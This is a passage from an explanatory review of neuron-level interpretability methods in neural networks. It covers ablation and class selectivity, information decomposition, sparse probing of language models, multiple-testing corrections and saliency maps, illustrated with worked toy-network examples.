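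Neuron B scores zero in every column. It detects its feature as cleanly as neuron A does, but nobody labelled that feature, so no score based on this label can identify the neuron. Scores based on class labels would also miss a curve-detecting neuron in a real classifier if curves were equally common in every class.

### Ranking across the network and within a layer

Amjad and colleagues used fully connected networks, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. The networks for MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST, had 784 inputs (one per pixel) and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Those for CIFAR-10 had 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons. All the networks had 10 outputs. They trained 50 networks for each set-up on the first two datasets and 35 on CIFAR-10 to average out the effects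 of random starting weights.

Amjad and colleagues also used cumulative ablation instead of removing one neuron at a time. If several neurons carry the same information, removing any one of them does little harm, so single ablations can make all of them look unimportant. In cumulative ablation, they ranked the neurons by a score and set more and more of them to zero, starting from the bottom or the top of the ranking. If the score tracks importance, starting from the bottom should do less damage than removing neurons in random order, and starting from the top should do more.

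When they ranked all the hidden neurons of the MNIST networks together by entropy or mutual information, removing the lowest-scoring neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, and large in networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. KL selectivity did slightly better than random in these networks, but not in all the others they tried.

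Ranking the neurons of each layer separately reversed the result for networks with ReLU neurons. In the first hidden layer of the FashionMNIST networks, all three scores passed the test in both directions, though entropy less clearly. In the second hidden layer, removing the neurons with the highest mutual information or KL selectivity did the most damage. KL selectivity was less reliable at the bottom of that layer's ranking, because removing the lowest-scoring neurons first did more damage than removing neurons at random. The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were broadly similar.

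This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose three neurons in the first layer have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits of mutual information with the class, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 4, 5 and 6 points. Three neurons in the second layer have 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 bits, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. The rank correlation between mutual information and lost accuracy is 1 within each layer but −0.54 across all six neurons.

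The real networks had this structure. Neurons in the first layer detected general features that carry little information about the class by themselves, but the second layer depended on them to recognise anything. In the dropout networks, most first-layer neurons had less mutual information than any second-layer neuron. Ranking all the neurons together and removing the lowest first therefore eliminated almost all of the first layer before any of the second, and accuracy collapsed as the number of removed neurons approached 100.

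The second layer also seems to have had redundant neurons. Individual neurons became more informative about the class with depth, even though a layer as a whole cannot contain more information about the class than the layer it is computed from. Since both hidden layers had 100 neurons, this suggests that the neurons in the second layer repeated more of each other's information. Amjad and colleagues concluded that comparing these scores across layers is "ill-advised", and they recommended that anyone using them to prune a network do so one layer at a time.

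### Limits of the layer-by-layer rule

Ranking within layers did not help in every network. In networks with sigmoid neurons, whose activation rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the scores were only very weakly related to importance. Results were also inconclusive for networks trained with dropout and batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's values using averages over a batch of training examples. These networks were more robust to random ablation, and using the scores to choose which neurons to ablate made little difference. Amjad and colleagues suspected that this kind of training makes the deeper layers more redundant.

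In the third hidden layer of a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, only about 70 of the 250 neurons seemed to be active. Removing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and removing all the others had almost no effect, so any score that separates active neurons from dead ones would have passed this test. In the fourth hidden layer, about 250 high-ranking neurons had to be removed before the network could no longer classify, although 100 of them were enough for full accuracy.

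Simpson's paradox does not fully explain the earlier findings either, because Morcos and colleagues computed correlations within each layer of their convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. They used batch normalisation in these networks and ablated one neuron at a time, and either choice could account for the disagreement with Amjad and colleagues.

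Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, later applied cumulative ablation to a much larger network, the 50-layer ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet. They divided it into four successive modules and ranked the neurons in each by the selectivity index. Removing the most selective neurons first did less damage than removing neurons at random in the first three modules, but more in the last, as one would expect close to the output. Each module contains several layers, so this is not quite a layer-by-layer test, but it suggests that using cumulative ablation is not enough to make class selectivity a good guide to importance in convolutional networks. Comparing neurons within a layer avoids one serious error, but the comparison still needs an ablation test on the kind of network in question.

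### Training networks without class selectivity

Ablation shows what happens when someone removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. It does not show whether the network needed to learn selective neurons in the first place. To find out, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added the selectivity index to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

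A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. Setting α to −1 lowered the average selectivity of an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised its test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 changed accuracy by only 2%. Even small rewards for selectivity were harmful, and with α = 5 accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

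A network could satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by finding the weighted sums of neurons with the highest selectivity. The selectivity of these sums also fell as the penalty grew, so the penalty reduced selectivity more generally.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in a position paper, *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks function, and that researchers should pay more attention to representations spread across many neurons. Ranadive and colleagues found a partial exception. In ResNet-50, selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell in all but the last module. Penalising selectivity in the first three modules from the start of training reduced final accuracy,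 but starting the penalty after the first pass made little difference. They describe the selective neurons that remain in these modules as a vestige of early training.

These experiments are good evidence against treating class selectivity as a sign of importance, but weaker evidence against interpretable neurons in general. A curve detector may help recognise hundreds of classes, so its class selectivity would be low. A penalty on class selectivity therefore creates little pressure to remove the detector during training.

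Selective neurons did matter in two 2026 experiments on other kinds of model. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* used LAPE, the entropy score for finding language-specific neurons, to find neurons selective for classes of sound in a general-purpose audio model. Switching off 26 neurons associated with both classical music and jazz affected how well the model classified genres, while switching off random neurons had no effect.

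*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) describes an even smaller intervention, on 28 neurons, or about 0.006% of those in a language model. The researchers scored each neuron's impact on many inputs and chose the neurons whose average impact differed most between random inputs and examples from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. Switching these off reduced performance by 17.8%, while switching off the 28 neurons with the highest average impact, or 28 random ones, had a negligible effect. Comparing target inputs with random ones evidently helped find neurons that matter for the task, but the method starts from a measure of impact, so it does not test whether mutual information would find the same neurons.

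### Redundancy and synergy

A score computed for one neuron at a time cannot show what the neuron adds to the others. Amjad and colleagues give three examples, the simplest of which is a pair of neurons with identical activations. If we add a copy of neuron A to the example network and use feature A as the label, both neurons have 1 bit of mutual information with the label. A screen would select both, although the network needs only one of them.

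KL selectivity can produce a similar failure when one class is much easier to recognise than the rest. Every neuron in a layer may then have its highest divergence for that class. Keeping the top-ranked neurons would leave a network with many neurons that detect the easy class, and it may be unable to tell the other classes apart.

The opposite error occurs when neurons are informative only in combination. In the example network, let the label be 1 when exactly one of the two features is present (exclusive or). Neurons A and B each fire on half the inputs with label 1 and half the inputs with label 0, so neither has any mutual information with the label, although together they determine it. The AND and OR neurons still have 0.311 bits each, so a ranking by mutual information would put A and B, the network's two cleanest detectors, last.

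Amjad and colleagues proposed partial information decomposition to deal with these cases. It divides the information that two neurons together carry about a label into four parts, as Riedl and Rosas (2026) set out in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*:

I(T1, T2; Y) = redundant + unique to T1 + unique to T2 + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either neuron, and synergistic information only from both together. The mutual information of T1 alone is the redundant part plus the part unique to T1, and likewise for T2. The mutual information of both neurons together is the sum of all four parts. These three equations have four unknowns, so the decomposition needs one more definition. A common choice is to set the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two neurons' individual mutual informations.

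| Neurons | Label | Redundant (bits) | Unique to each (bits) | Synergistic (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and a copy of A | Whether A is present | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | Whether exactly one is present | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | Which of the four combinations is present | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows are what one would want, but the third is not. Neuron A reveals only whether feature A is present, and neuron B only whether feature B is. Since the features are independent, each neuron should have 1 bit of unique information. Riedl and Rosas point out that outside certain special cases this definition gives only an upper limit on redundancy. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, but no definition can have all the properties they want, so the user has to choose one that suits the problem.

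With a suitable definition, Amjad and colleagues would assign little importance to neurons whose information is entirely redundant. They suggest that unique information may deserve more weight in deep layers and synergistic information more in shallow ones. However, the number of parts grows so fast that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more variables, and even the smallest hidden layers in their experiments had 100 neurons.

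Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, used O-information, a summary that takes less computation. It is positive when redundancy dominates a group of variables and negative when synergy does. For two identical neurons and their label it is +1 bit, and for the exclusive-or case it is −1 bit. They trained 20 small networks on MNIST, each with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and searched for the most redundant and most synergistic groups in each layer. Redundancy dominated the first layer and synergy the last, which seems to contradict the claim that deeper layers are more redundant.

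They then retrained parts of the networks from their initial weights. Parts chosen for synergy lost the least accuracy, while parts chosen by the mutual information of single neurons did about as well as random ones. This is further evidence against scoring neurons one by one, but it doesn't settle which layers are redundant. Their layers were only a fifth as wide as those of Amjad and colleagues, which leaves less room for spare neurons. Their estimate of O-information also treats the rescaled variables as jointly Gaussian, so it depends only on correlations between pairs and would give the exclusive-or case a value of zero.

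In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) tested for synergy in current language models, using attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, instead of neurons. They recorded the size of each head's output while models generated 100 tokens. For every pair of heads, they estimated the synergy and redundancy in the information that the pair's activity carried about its own later activity, which required no class labels. In Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, synergy was strongest in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. A DeepSeek model showed the same pattern when they measured its experts, blocks that the model uses selectively for different tokens.

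Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads lowered accuracy on a mathematics test much more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to the redundant heads lowered accuracy least. However, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues ranked the heads across the whole model, and the most synergistic ones were concentrated in the middle layers. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of synergy and depth, as the whole-network rankings of neurons did. Adding noise to the more and less synergistic heads of a single layer would separate the two effects.

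## Mutual information with human concepts in language and tabular models

Researchers can compute each neuron's mutual information with labels other than class labels, such as whether a passage is in French or whether a patient has heart failure. They can therefore choose a concept and search a model for neurons that track it, even if nobody trained the model to identify it.

### Sparse probing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran a large search of this kind on seven Pythia models, which are open language models from the research group EleutherAI. The models have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. The team labelled text for more than 100 features, including the language of a parliamentary speech, the programming language of a file, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a named person.

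They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to predict a label. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. A k-sparse probe gives a non-zero weight to at most k neurons in a layer. A 1-sparse probe is therefore a threshold on one neuron, and if it predicts a concept well, that neuron is a candidate for an interpretable unit.

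The hard part is choosing the k neurons. A layer of the largest Pythia model has 16,384 neurons, which form 134 million pairs and more than 10^29 groups of eight. Researchers therefore usually score each neuron separately and keep the k highest. Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of choosing:

- mean difference, the gap between a neuron's average activation on inputs with the feature and on inputs without it
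- the F-statistic, which compares the variation between those two groups with the variation inside them
- mutual information between the activation and the label
- dense-probe weights, the sizes of the weights in a probe trained on many neurons at once, with a penalty on large weights that pushes many of them to zero
- optimal sparse probing, an algorithm that searches for the best group of k neurons and, given enough time, can prove that no other group fits the training data better

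Mutual information with a yes-or-no label cannot exceed 1 bit, so it stays finite for continuous activations, and Gurnee and colleagues could estimate it without binning the activations. For each input, their nearest-neighbour method finds the closest activations among inputs with the same label, then counts how many inputs with either label are at least that close. If most of those inputs share its label, the activation is informative about the label.

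The table applies two of these scores to the example network, with the presence of feature A as the label. The mutual information uses exact activation values. The last three columns treat the neuron's firing as a prediction that A is present. Precision is the share of those predictions that are right, recall is the share of inputs with A on which the neuron fires, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

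| Neuron | Mean difference | Mutual information (bits) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0.311 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| OR | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mean difference ranks OR above A because OR's activations are larger. Mutual information does not depend on their scale, so it ranks A first. Precision and recall can also indicate how a neuron's firing differs from the label. High precision with low recall, as in AND, suggests that the neuron tracks something narrower than the label. Low precision with high recall, as in OR, suggests that it tracks something broader or several features at once. In the largest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fired on every passive verb but also on neighbouring prepositions, and another that fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

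### Comparing the rankings

Gurnee and colleagues trained a new logistic regression on the neurons selected by each ranking and measured F1 on held-out text. The scores below are averages over models and features, using the best layer for each combination.

| Ranking | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Runtime (seconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
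| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| Dense-probe weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Mutual information took about 110 times as long to compute as mean difference and did no better. Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference when speed matters most, and suggest using it to find promising neurons before refining the choice with a slower method. Mean difference is still in use. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes ranking neurons and learned features by absolute mean difference on 113 classification tasks, in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

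However, the comparison favoured mean difference. To save computation, Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons with the highest mean difference in each layer, or 50 for optimal sparse probing, so the other methods could only rank neurons that mean difference had already selected. Linear probes also miss nonlinear relationships that mutual information can detect. Suppose a neuron's activation is always 1 when a feature is present, and 0 or 2 equally often when it is absent. If the feature is present half the time, the neuron has 1 bit of mutual information with it, but its mean difference is zero and no single threshold separates the two groups. The results therefore support mean difference as a fast way to find neurons for linear probes, but they do not show that mutual information adds nothing.

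Rankings with similar scores can also select different neurons. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) compares two ways of finding neurons in BERT, an older language model, that distinguish human writing from AI writing. One method selected neurons by their weights in a dense probe, the other scored each neuron alone, and the two selections overlapped little. For text from four of the AI models, a probe restricted to the 58 to 74 neurons from the first method lost at most 0.11 percentage points of performance. With the 238 to 784 neurons from the second, it lost between 0.52 and 6.90 points. A plausible reason is redundancy, since a dense probe gains little from a neuron that repeats information from other neurons.

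### Neurons against random directions

Gurnee and colleagues compared real neurons with random mixtures of neurons, as did the later search for universal neurons. They used 21 compound words, such as "social security", in early layers of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. They trained 1-sparse probes on the 100 neurons and the 100 mixtures with the largest mean differences, then compared the best 50 of each.

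On average across five random sets of mixtures, the neurons predicted the compound words better than the mixtures did. Usually one to five neurons stood out clearly from the rest. This supports scoring individual neurons, but the evidence covers only one kind of feature in a few layers of one model.

### How negative examples decide what a probe finds

A probe learns to separate the examples researchers give it, so its score depends heavily on which negative examples, or inputs without the concept, they choose. Suppose researchers are looking for a neuron that detects politicians. If every example is a person's name, a neuron that responds to all political content, including "The Democratic Party", can score perfectly, because none of the negative examples is political. If the negative examples are random tokens, a neuron that responds to any person scores almost as well, because few random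 tokens name anyone. Ruling out both neurons requires negative examples that include other people's names and political text that names no politician.

The compound words illustrate the problem in a real model. The negative examples contained one word of each compound without the other, such as "social" followed by something other than "security". Gurnee and colleagues found many individual neurons that separated these examples from the compounds almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so none of them was a "social security" neuron. But when Gurnee and colleagues summed the activations of three such neurons, the total was nearly always higher for "social security" than for anything else, as one would expect from superposition.

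Rare features create another difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that predicted the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, although paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The others were section titles, which are too rare to appear often in a random sample of negative examples.

For example, suppose a feature occurs on one token in 1,000, and a neuron fires on all of those tokens and on 0.2% of the others. In a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, its precision is 0.998. In ordinary text, it fires on about two tokens without the feature for every one with it, so its precision is only 0.33.

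Even a broad sample of text may correct a neuron's label without establishing exactly what the neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to identify particular kinds of athlete, but the average activation for each token suggested that most responded to a sport in general, and the ice hockey neuron appeared to respond to Canada.

### Multiple testing

A search through every neuron also produces matches by chance. The p-value of a score is the probability of getting a score at least as high when the neuron and the concept are unrelated. Researchers often accept p-values below 0.05. At that threshold, about 22,900 of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B would pass for a concept even if none of them were related to it. For 113 concepts, the expected number of false hits would be about 2.6 million.

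The same problem arises in brain imaging, where researchers test thousands of small volumes of the brain at once. *Go Figure* (2025), an article on neuroscience images, recounts a well-known demonstration from 2009 in which researchers scanned a dead salmon. The scan showed apparent activity, which disappeared when the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For one concept in Llama 3.1 8B, a neuron would need a p-value below about 1.1 × 10^-7. This threshold keeps the probability of any false hit at or below 5%, but it can exclude many neurons with weaker but real relationships to the concept.

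Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false hits among the selected neurons. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) describes this for possible connections between 80 neurons. There are 6,320 directed pairs, so a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 316 false discoveries if no connections existed and the tests were independent. The correction used there, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one, in position i, that satisfies

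p_i ≤ iα / (m × c(m)), where c(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m

It then accepts every result up to that position. m is the number of tests and α is the permitted false discovery rate. The factor c(m) makes the guarantee hold however the tests depend on one another, which is useful because neurons in a network are rarely independent. For the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and a rate of 10%, the first result must have a p-value below 1.6 × 10^-8, and the thousandth must have one below 1.6 × 10^-5.

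A relationship can still be too weak to be useful after both corrections. For example, a neuron that fires on 10.1% of French tokens and 10% of other tokens would pass the Bonferroni threshold above with ten million independent tokens of each kind. It would be almost useless for recognising French, so a screen also needs to check the effect size.

### Diagnostic codes in TabPFN

Knauer and Rodner (2026, *In Search of Grandmother Cells*) looked for the equivalent of "grandmother cells" in TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. A grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to a single concept, such as one's grandmother. The screen included a correction for multiple testing.

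They gave TabPFN records from a hospital emergency department and had it predict four outcomes, such as whether a patient would need intensive care within 12 hours. Their concepts were diagnostic codes from the International Classification of Diseases, at three levels of detail, from 24 broad categories to 5,684 specific diagnoses. They scored 192 numbers from each of TabPFN's 12 layers, 2,304 in all. They call these numbers neurons, but the numbers are coordinates of the layers' outputs, so the case for a privileged basis is weaker.

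For each concept, Knauer and Rodner ranked the 2,304 neurons by mutual information. If r neurons have at least as much mutual information with concept j as neuron i does, counting neuron i itself, then

surprisal(i, j) = −ln(r / 2,304)

The top-ranked neuron has r = 1 and a surprisal of ln 2,304, or 7.74, and the bottom-ranked one has a surprisal of 0. Because surprisal depends only on rank, the top neuron for each concept has a surprisal of 7.74, even if no neuron is very informative about that concept.

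Selectivity is the share of a neuron's total surprisal that belongs to one concept:

selectivity(i, j) = surprisal(i, j) / (sum of surprisal(i, c) over all concepts c)

In the example network, with A and B as the concepts, neuron A ranks first of four for A and last for B. Its surprisals are 1.39 and 0, so its selectivity for A is 1. OR ranks second for both concepts and AND ranks third for both, so each has a selectivity of 0.5.

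For each of the four outcomes, Knauer and Rodner picked the pair of neuron and concept with the best combination of surprisal and selectivity.

| Outcome | Concept | Surprisal | Rank of 2,304 | Selectivity | Corrected p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensive care within 12 hours | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.0000021 |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7 | 0.62 | 0.0057 |
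| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Death or intensive care | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The ranks can be calculated from the surprisals. For intensive care, e^-6.13 is about 0.00217, and multiplying by 2,304 gives 5, so the neuron was the fifth most informative about congenital malformations. Its selectivity of 0.73 means that its surprisals for all the concepts added up to about 8.4, with only 2.3 coming from the other concepts. Surprisal averages about 1 per concept across neurons, so this neuron's selectivity was high partly because it was unusually uninformative about everything else.

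Only two of the four pairs were statistically significant. No neuron had a selectivity above 0.73, and Knauer and Rodner concluded that they had not found a grandmother cell.

### What the p-values assume

To calculate p-values, Knauer and Rodner assumed that an indifferent neuron is equally likely to have any rank for any concept. Its surprisals then follow an exponential distribution, and with C concepts the probability of a selectivity of at least s is

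P(selectivity ≥ s) = (1 − s)^(C − 1)

A selectivity of 0.73 has a probability of 0.27 with two concepts and about 1.6 × 10^-11 with 20. Knauer and Rodner warn that smaller sets of concepts tend to give higher selectivity, and that the score ignores any concept outside the set.

Knauer and Rodner's combined test takes the smaller of the p-values for surprisal and selectivity and multiplies it by the number of tests, 2 × 2,304 × C. The lowest possible p-value for surprisal is 1/2,304, which becomes 2C after the correction. Since 2C is always above 1, a high rank can never be significant by itself. As they acknowledge, selectivity effectively determines the result.

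The formula also requires the scores to be independent across neurons and across concepts. Knauer and Rodner point out that this assumption ignores the structure of the network and of the diagnostic codes. For example, later layers build on earlier ones, and every patient with cardiogenic shock also has the code for shock. The very small p-value for intensive care is therefore less convincing than it looks.

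### Permutation tests in ConceptTracer

In the follow-up, *ConceptTracer*, Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026) replaced the formula with a permutation test. They shuffled the patients' diagnoses many times, which breaks any connection between activations and concepts, and counted how often the shuffled data produced a score at least as high as the real one. Each shuffle moved a patient's diagnoses as a set. This preserved the relationships among the diagnoses and among the neurons, so the test did not have to assume that the diagnoses were independent of one another, or that the neurons were.

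To correct for multiple testing, they took the highest score across all pairs in each shuffle and counted a real score as significant only if it exceeded nearly all of these maxima. They also replaced the rank-based surprisal with mutual information rescaled to between 0 and 1, so a neuron no longer scored well merely by ranking first among weak candidates.

Knauer and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the neurons were significantly salient (their term for informative about a concept) and selective. The leading concepts also differed from those in the January results, and included mental disorders, heart failure, cancer and obesity. They had dropped codes with fewer than 100 cases, but all 24 broad categories passed that filter, so congenital malformations and transport accidents could still have appeared. They had also switched to a newer version of TabPFN with twice as many layers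 and removed patients who appeared in both the training and test data. With several changes at once, it is unclear why the earlier concepts disappeared, but their disappearance is a reason to be cautious about the January results.

Both studies report that an exhaustive search found more salient and selective neurons than sparse probes did. This is weak evidence that the search is better at finding interpretable units, because the search optimises the same scores used to compare the methods. A fairer test would measure how well descriptions of each method's neurons predict their activations on new data.

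Permutation tests with shuffled labels also can't show whether training created the relationship. A neuron in an untrained network may pass such a test simply because its inputs contain information about the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing explanations with those from other null models, including networks with random weights. Comparing trained neurons with untrained ones would show whether the relationship exists without training.

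### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identified another problem with using probes to find neurons. Researchers had often used a probe to rank neurons, then judged the ranking by the same probe's accuracy when it was given only the top-ranked neurons. High accuracy could therefore come from a good probe rather than a good ranking.

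Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by pairing probes with each other's rankings. A linear probe ranked neurons by its weights. A Gaussian probe, which modeled activations as normally distributed, ranked them by adding one at a time according to how much each improved its performance. They also ranked neurons by mean difference, which requires no probe, and tried random and reversed rankings. They ran these tests on two multilingual models, M-BERT and XLM-R, with grammatical attributes such as tense and gender in nine languages. As with TabPFN, the neurons were coordinates of layer outputs. Each layer of M-BERT and XLM-R had 768.

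In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer in M-BERT, each proper ranking beat a random one and a random one beat a reversed one, as expected. In the others, one probe with a random or even reversed ranking could beat the other probe with its own proper ranking. The Gaussian probe sometimes won because it was better at memorising which words had which labels, and sometimes lost to the linear probe because the activations did not follow bell curves. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this confusion by training the same kind of probe on the neurons from every ranking.

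### Encoded and used information

Even an accurate ranking shows only that information can be read from a neuron's activation, not that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues found both cases in the Pythia models. In the smallest model, ablating a single neuron that responded to French raised the loss on French text by 8%, with little effect on other text. But ablating neurons that predicted people's gender or occupation barely changed the models' ability to classify those people. The models may have computed this information elsewhere, or other neurons may have provided the same information.

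Antverg and Belinkov first tried to measure neuron use by setting neurons to zero. In most cases, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 did not affect M-BERT's output. When they zeroed enough neurons to cause errors, the model mostly produced common words or meaningless punctuation, which revealed little about the attribute.

They had more success with an intervention they call translation. To change a verb from present to past, they took the difference between the average activations for past and present verbs and added a multiple of it to the highest-ranked neurons. They counted the change as a success when the model produced the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table gives the success rate in M-BERT's last layer at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

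| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Mean difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian ranking was best at choosing small sets of neurons for probes, but it was usually worst at choosing neurons that change the model's output. Mean difference usually trailed both other rankings with probes, but it generally changed the output more often and with fewer neurons. How easily a probe can read a neuron is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses it.

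However, the neurons were not exclusive to the attribute. When Antverg and Belinkov changed 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2, the model's output was wrong 49% of the time, but only 37% of its outputs were the right word in a different form. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with SAE features in two language models. Most features were informative about only one of four concepts, such as tense or sentiment, but changing the top feature for one concept often affected several others.

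The size of mean difference's advantage is also uncertain. Translation moves each neuron in proportion to its mean difference, so the neurons that mean difference ranks highest tend to receive the largest changes. In XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as mean difference, but mean difference again led in most tests on three single-language models. Changing every ranking's neurons by the same total amount would show how much of the lead comes from selecting neurons that the model uses.

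## Saliency maps of single neurons

A saliency map scores each part of an input by its effect on a neuron's activation. A person then looks at the high-scoring parts and tries to name what they show. Unlike probes and mutual information, this method does not require a list of concepts before the search begins.

### Gradients and their variants

The simplest map is the gradient of the neuron's activation a with respect to the input x:

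map(x) = ∂a/∂x

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the neuron's activation changes when one part of the input increases slightly. Backpropagation computes the gradient by working back from the neuron one layer at a time. The gradient passed back through a ReLU that is off is zero. The table gives the gradients in the example network, with the entry for x1 first.

| Input (x1, x2) | Neuron A | Neuron AND | Neuron OR | Neuron B |
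| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 2) |

At (1, 1), AND and OR have the same map. At (0, 0), every map is blank because a small change to the input leaves all four neurons off, although adding feature A would activate the A and OR neurons. At (1, 0), OR's map gives the absent feature B as much weight as A, since increasing either input would raise the activation.

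Researchers have proposed many variants:

- Gradient times input, x ⊙ ∂a/∂x, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding input value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to x. It then multiplies the average by the difference between x and the baseline. The entries add up to the difference in activation between the two.
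- Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero whenever they pass back through a ReLU.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps of several noisy copies of the input. *Saliency Maps*, a textbook chapter, gives the suggested settings as 50 copies and noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the input's range.
- Occlusion uses no gradient. It covers one part of the input at a time and records how far the activation falls.

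To see how these differ, we can add a neuron one layer up, Count = ReLU(OR − AND), whose activation is the number of features present (0, 1, 1 or 2). The table shows each map at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline and 20% noise for SmoothGrad.

| Method | AND | OR | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) |
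| SmoothGrad | (1.92, 1.92) | (2, 2) | (0.08, 0.08) |
| Integrated gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Occlusion | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) |

Both features matter to Count, but the neuron is saturated. Its gradient is zero because a small increase in either input raises OR and AND equally, and their contributions cancel. Guided backpropagation highlights both features only because it discards AND's negative contribution, so its map doesn't show the neuron's actual sensitivity. Integrated gradients and occlusion also recover both features.

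Occlusion is the only method here that clearly separates AND from OR. Removing one feature eliminates all of AND's activation but only two-thirds of OR's. With integrated gradients, the two maps differ only in scale, because their entries add up to activations of 1 and 3. However, occlusion is slow. Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that mapping one image takes hundreds of runs of the network, and that the choice of what to cover parts of the image with is arbitrary.

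Multiplying by the input also makes a map depend on how the data are coded. *Saliency Maps* describes an experiment in which researchers added the same constant to every image and adjusted the first layer's biases to compensate. The network's predictions stayed the same, but some explanations changed. The same happens in the example network if we code an absent feature as 1 and a present one as 2, and lower OR's bias from −1 to −5. OR's activations are unchanged, but when only A is present, gradient times input changes from (2, 0) to (4, 2), which gives the absent feature half the score of the present one.

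### From maps to a description

A single map is rarely enough to judge a neuron. The usual procedure is to map many inputs that activate the neuron and check whether the highlighted parts share a feature. In the original coding, gradient times input for OR highlights A on one input, B on another and both on the third. No feature is common to all three, so OR looks polysemantic. AND activates on only one input, where the map highlights both features.

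The collection of maps separates two neurons that have identical maps at (1, 1), but only if it includes maps for inputs that activate the neurons weakly, because (1, 1) is the input that activates both neurons most strongly.

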